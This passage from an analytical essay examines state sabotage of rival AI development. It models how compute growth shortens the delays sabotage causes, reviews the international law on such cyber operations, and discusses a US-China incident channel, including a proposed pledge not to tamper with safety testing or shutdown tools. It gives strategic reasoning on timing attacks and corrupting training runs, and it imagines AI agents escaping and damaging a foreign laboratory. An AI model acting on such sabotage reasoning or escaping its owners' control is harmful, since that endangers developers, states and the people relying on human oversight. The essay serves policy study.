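So the same 20% loss that delayed the tunnel by six months delays the AI project by about 1.2 months. The delay would be no longer if the threshold were twice as far away.

| Share of the work lost | Delay to a 24-month project at a constant rate | Delay if effective compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 3.6 months |
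| 90% | 18 years | 12 months |

The delay depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it only doubled each year, a 20% loss would set a project back nearly four months. If it grew a hundredfold each year, perhaps because AI systems had started improving themselves, the same loss would set the project back about two and a half weeks. Sabotage would therefore cause the shortest delays when growth is fastest, which is the situation that most worries its advocates.

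Timing matters even more than the size of the loss. Suppose the saboteurs cause a 20% loss throughout the first year of a two-year project, and then the victim finds them and throws them out. The tunnel is still 2.4 months late, but the AI project is only about three days late, because it does roughly nine-tenths of its computing in the final year.

A strategy of small cumulative gains is poorly suited to sabotaging a fast-growing computing project, because growth soon makes the earlier losses trivial. The persistence theorists' best examples involve gains that keep their value. A dollar that North Korea stole in 2017 was still worth roughly a dollar to its missile programme in 2019. A saboteur of a computing project would do better to do the opposite of what these theorists advise and save its access for the last few months before the threshold, but it would have to know when those months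 were.

The problem is worse when a single threshold matters. If China loses fewer aircraft designs to American spies this year than last, it is better off, even though the spying continues. But suppose a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate everyone else. It gains little from five years of successful sabotage if its rival is delayed by only five weeks and still gets there first. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind in 2025. If so, and assuming tenfold growth a year, Chinese saboteurs would have to destroy about 68% of all American work to draw level, and the Americans would very likely notice.

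There are three ways in which the calculation might be too pessimistic about sabotage:

- The race might be very close. Five weeks could decide it, particularly if a small lead in automated AI research soon becomes a large one.
- The loss might come all at once. A hidden flaw that ruined a whole training run could cost months, unless the developers had saved an earlier version that was still sound.
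- The sabotage might slow growth itself, instead of taking a share of the output. If tenfold growth took 15 months rather than 12, the AI project would need 30 months instead of 24, the same six-month delay as the tunnel.

The last of these suggests that saboteurs who want a long delay should target sources of growth in computing, such as the supply of new chips, rather than training runs. Governments can restrict chips openly, without breaking into anything. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times.

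A threat of sabotage could slow growth too, even if it is never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a data centre deep underground would be prohibitively difficult to refit for ten times as many chips. A rival frightened enough to build underground might therefore lose more time to its own precautions than to any hacker, although its project would be harder to attack.

A single disabling attack, if it worked, would avoid the problem of small gains. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the intuition behind such attacks as "If you blow something up, it stops working," but questions whether this is true of AI development. A decisive result is even harder to achieve by hacking than by bombing. Michael Sulmeyer, who helped Nakasone present the doctrine in 2020, has since concluded that cyber weapons have almost always been tactical in practice.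 His *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) explains that attackers have struggled to predict what their attacks will do and to gather enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI might ease both problems, but for now a state that planned to stop a rival's project with a single cyberattack would be counting on something that has rarely happened.

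### Sovereignty, intervention and force

No treaty mentions the sabotage of AI projects, so general international law applies, and governments disagree about how it applies to hacking.

States disagree most about sovereignty. France announced in 2019 that it regards a cyberattack on French systems as a breach of its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on intervention. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that he saw too little agreement among states to establish a general ban on operations in foreign networks. International law doesn't generally forbid spying either. On the British view, therefore, a state that steals model weights probably breaks no international rule, though the theft breaks the victim's domestic law.

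The ban on intervention is better established. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to control choices that another state is entitled to make freely. Whether to develop advanced AI is presumably such a choice, at least until a treaty restricts it. A public threat to disable a project unless the rival stops looks plainly coercive. Covert degradation is less clear, because it doesn't pressure anyone to make a decision. Britain would still count it as coercion if it deprived the victim's government of control over the matter, but a government with a narrower definition might not. The classification is even less clear if the laboratory is a private company acting for its own reasons.

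Strategists generally prefer open threats to secret attacks, because a rival can respond to a threat by holding back. But lawyers will find an open threat easier to condemn than a secret attack. The United Nations Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so if the threatened attack would amount to force, the threat alone is unlawful.

What counts as force depends mainly on the harm done. The international lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed machinery. They could not agree whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. Burning out a data centre's power supply would raise the same question. Ruining a model without damaging any hardware is a newer problem. The Netherlands has said it cannot rule out that a cyber operation with very serious economic effects would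 count as force, and a single training run may cost a great deal. The question of force may come up more often if AI makes hacking as destructive as conventional weapons, as Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue it can in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026).

One of a saboteur's two main legal defences would be self-defence, which requires an armed attack or, on a common reading, an imminent one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see sabotaging a bid for superintelligence as self-defence. Existing law gives little support for that view. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a nuclear weapons programme that was still years from success, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. An unfinished AI model is at least as far from being an imminent attack as that reactor was.

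The other defence is the law of countermeasures. It allows a state that has suffered an unlawful act to respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, provided they stay short of force. The measures must be proportionate, aim to get the responsible state to stop, and end when it does. This defence fits the disruption of a laboratory's systems that a foreign government is using for hacking. If the hackers are criminals, or an AI agent acting on its own, the victim first has to show that the other state broke an obligation of its own, such as a duty to stop harmful activity on its territory. The defence doesn't cover attacking a project because of what it might become, since training a model isn't an unlawful act. In effect, lawyers are applying the compliance test.

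The law will not stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake, and a covert saboteur does not expect to have to explain itself. The law matters more for how other countries react if the operation is exposed, and for what rivals can say to each other about limits.

### The US–China incident channel

Rivals who rely on persistent engagement have almost no way to tell each other where the limits are. Whyte complained in 2020 that the strategy includes no concrete way to communicate besides the operations, and Healey and Snyder worry that a state has few other ways to warn a rival that its retaliation is becoming disproportionate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up something that might help them communicate.

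After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents involving the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though China's refers to AI throughout.

The experts VOA interviewed mostly expect the channel to deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would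 also include deliberate attacks *using* AI. None of them mentioned deliberate attacks *on* AI projects, and neither did Bessent. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

Even a channel for accidents could make sabotage less dangerous. Suppose that an American company's AI agents escaped and damaged a Chinese laboratory's computers during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing would suspect Cyber Command. A prompt and detailed warning from Washington might prevent retaliation, especially if it helped the laboratory stop the agents. But a real saboteur would have good reason to send the same message. China could believe the warning only if it came with evidence that was difficult to fake, such as records from the company, and the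 United States might be reluctant to share that evidence.

Using the channel to set limits on sabotage would be much more ambitious. Washington could privately tell Beijing which Chinese projects it considered intolerable and promise to leave the rest alone, and Beijing could do the same. This would provide the demand and the assurance that covert campaigns lack. But each government would have to admit that it was prepared to attack the other's laboratories, and neither could easily check whether the other was secretly breaking its promise.

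The two governments also want different things from the race. Frudd reports that Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. A rule that protected every project equally would favour the leader, while one that allowed attacks on whoever was ahead would favour China.

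The two governments might more easily reach a narrower agreement not to tamper with anything that keeps a powerful AI system under control, such as its safety testing or the tools its developers use to shut it down. A saboteur who corrupts a model can't be sure how it will fail, and a model that escaped its owner's control could harm the saboteur's country too. Neither side would give up much in the race by agreeing. The agreement would be hard to verify, like any limit on covert action, but each side would have some reason of its own to keep it.

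Recent diplomacy gives this idea a little support. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders cannot know exactly what it forbids.

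The channel was still mostly a promise. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and that he hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November, but there appears to be no public account that it took place.
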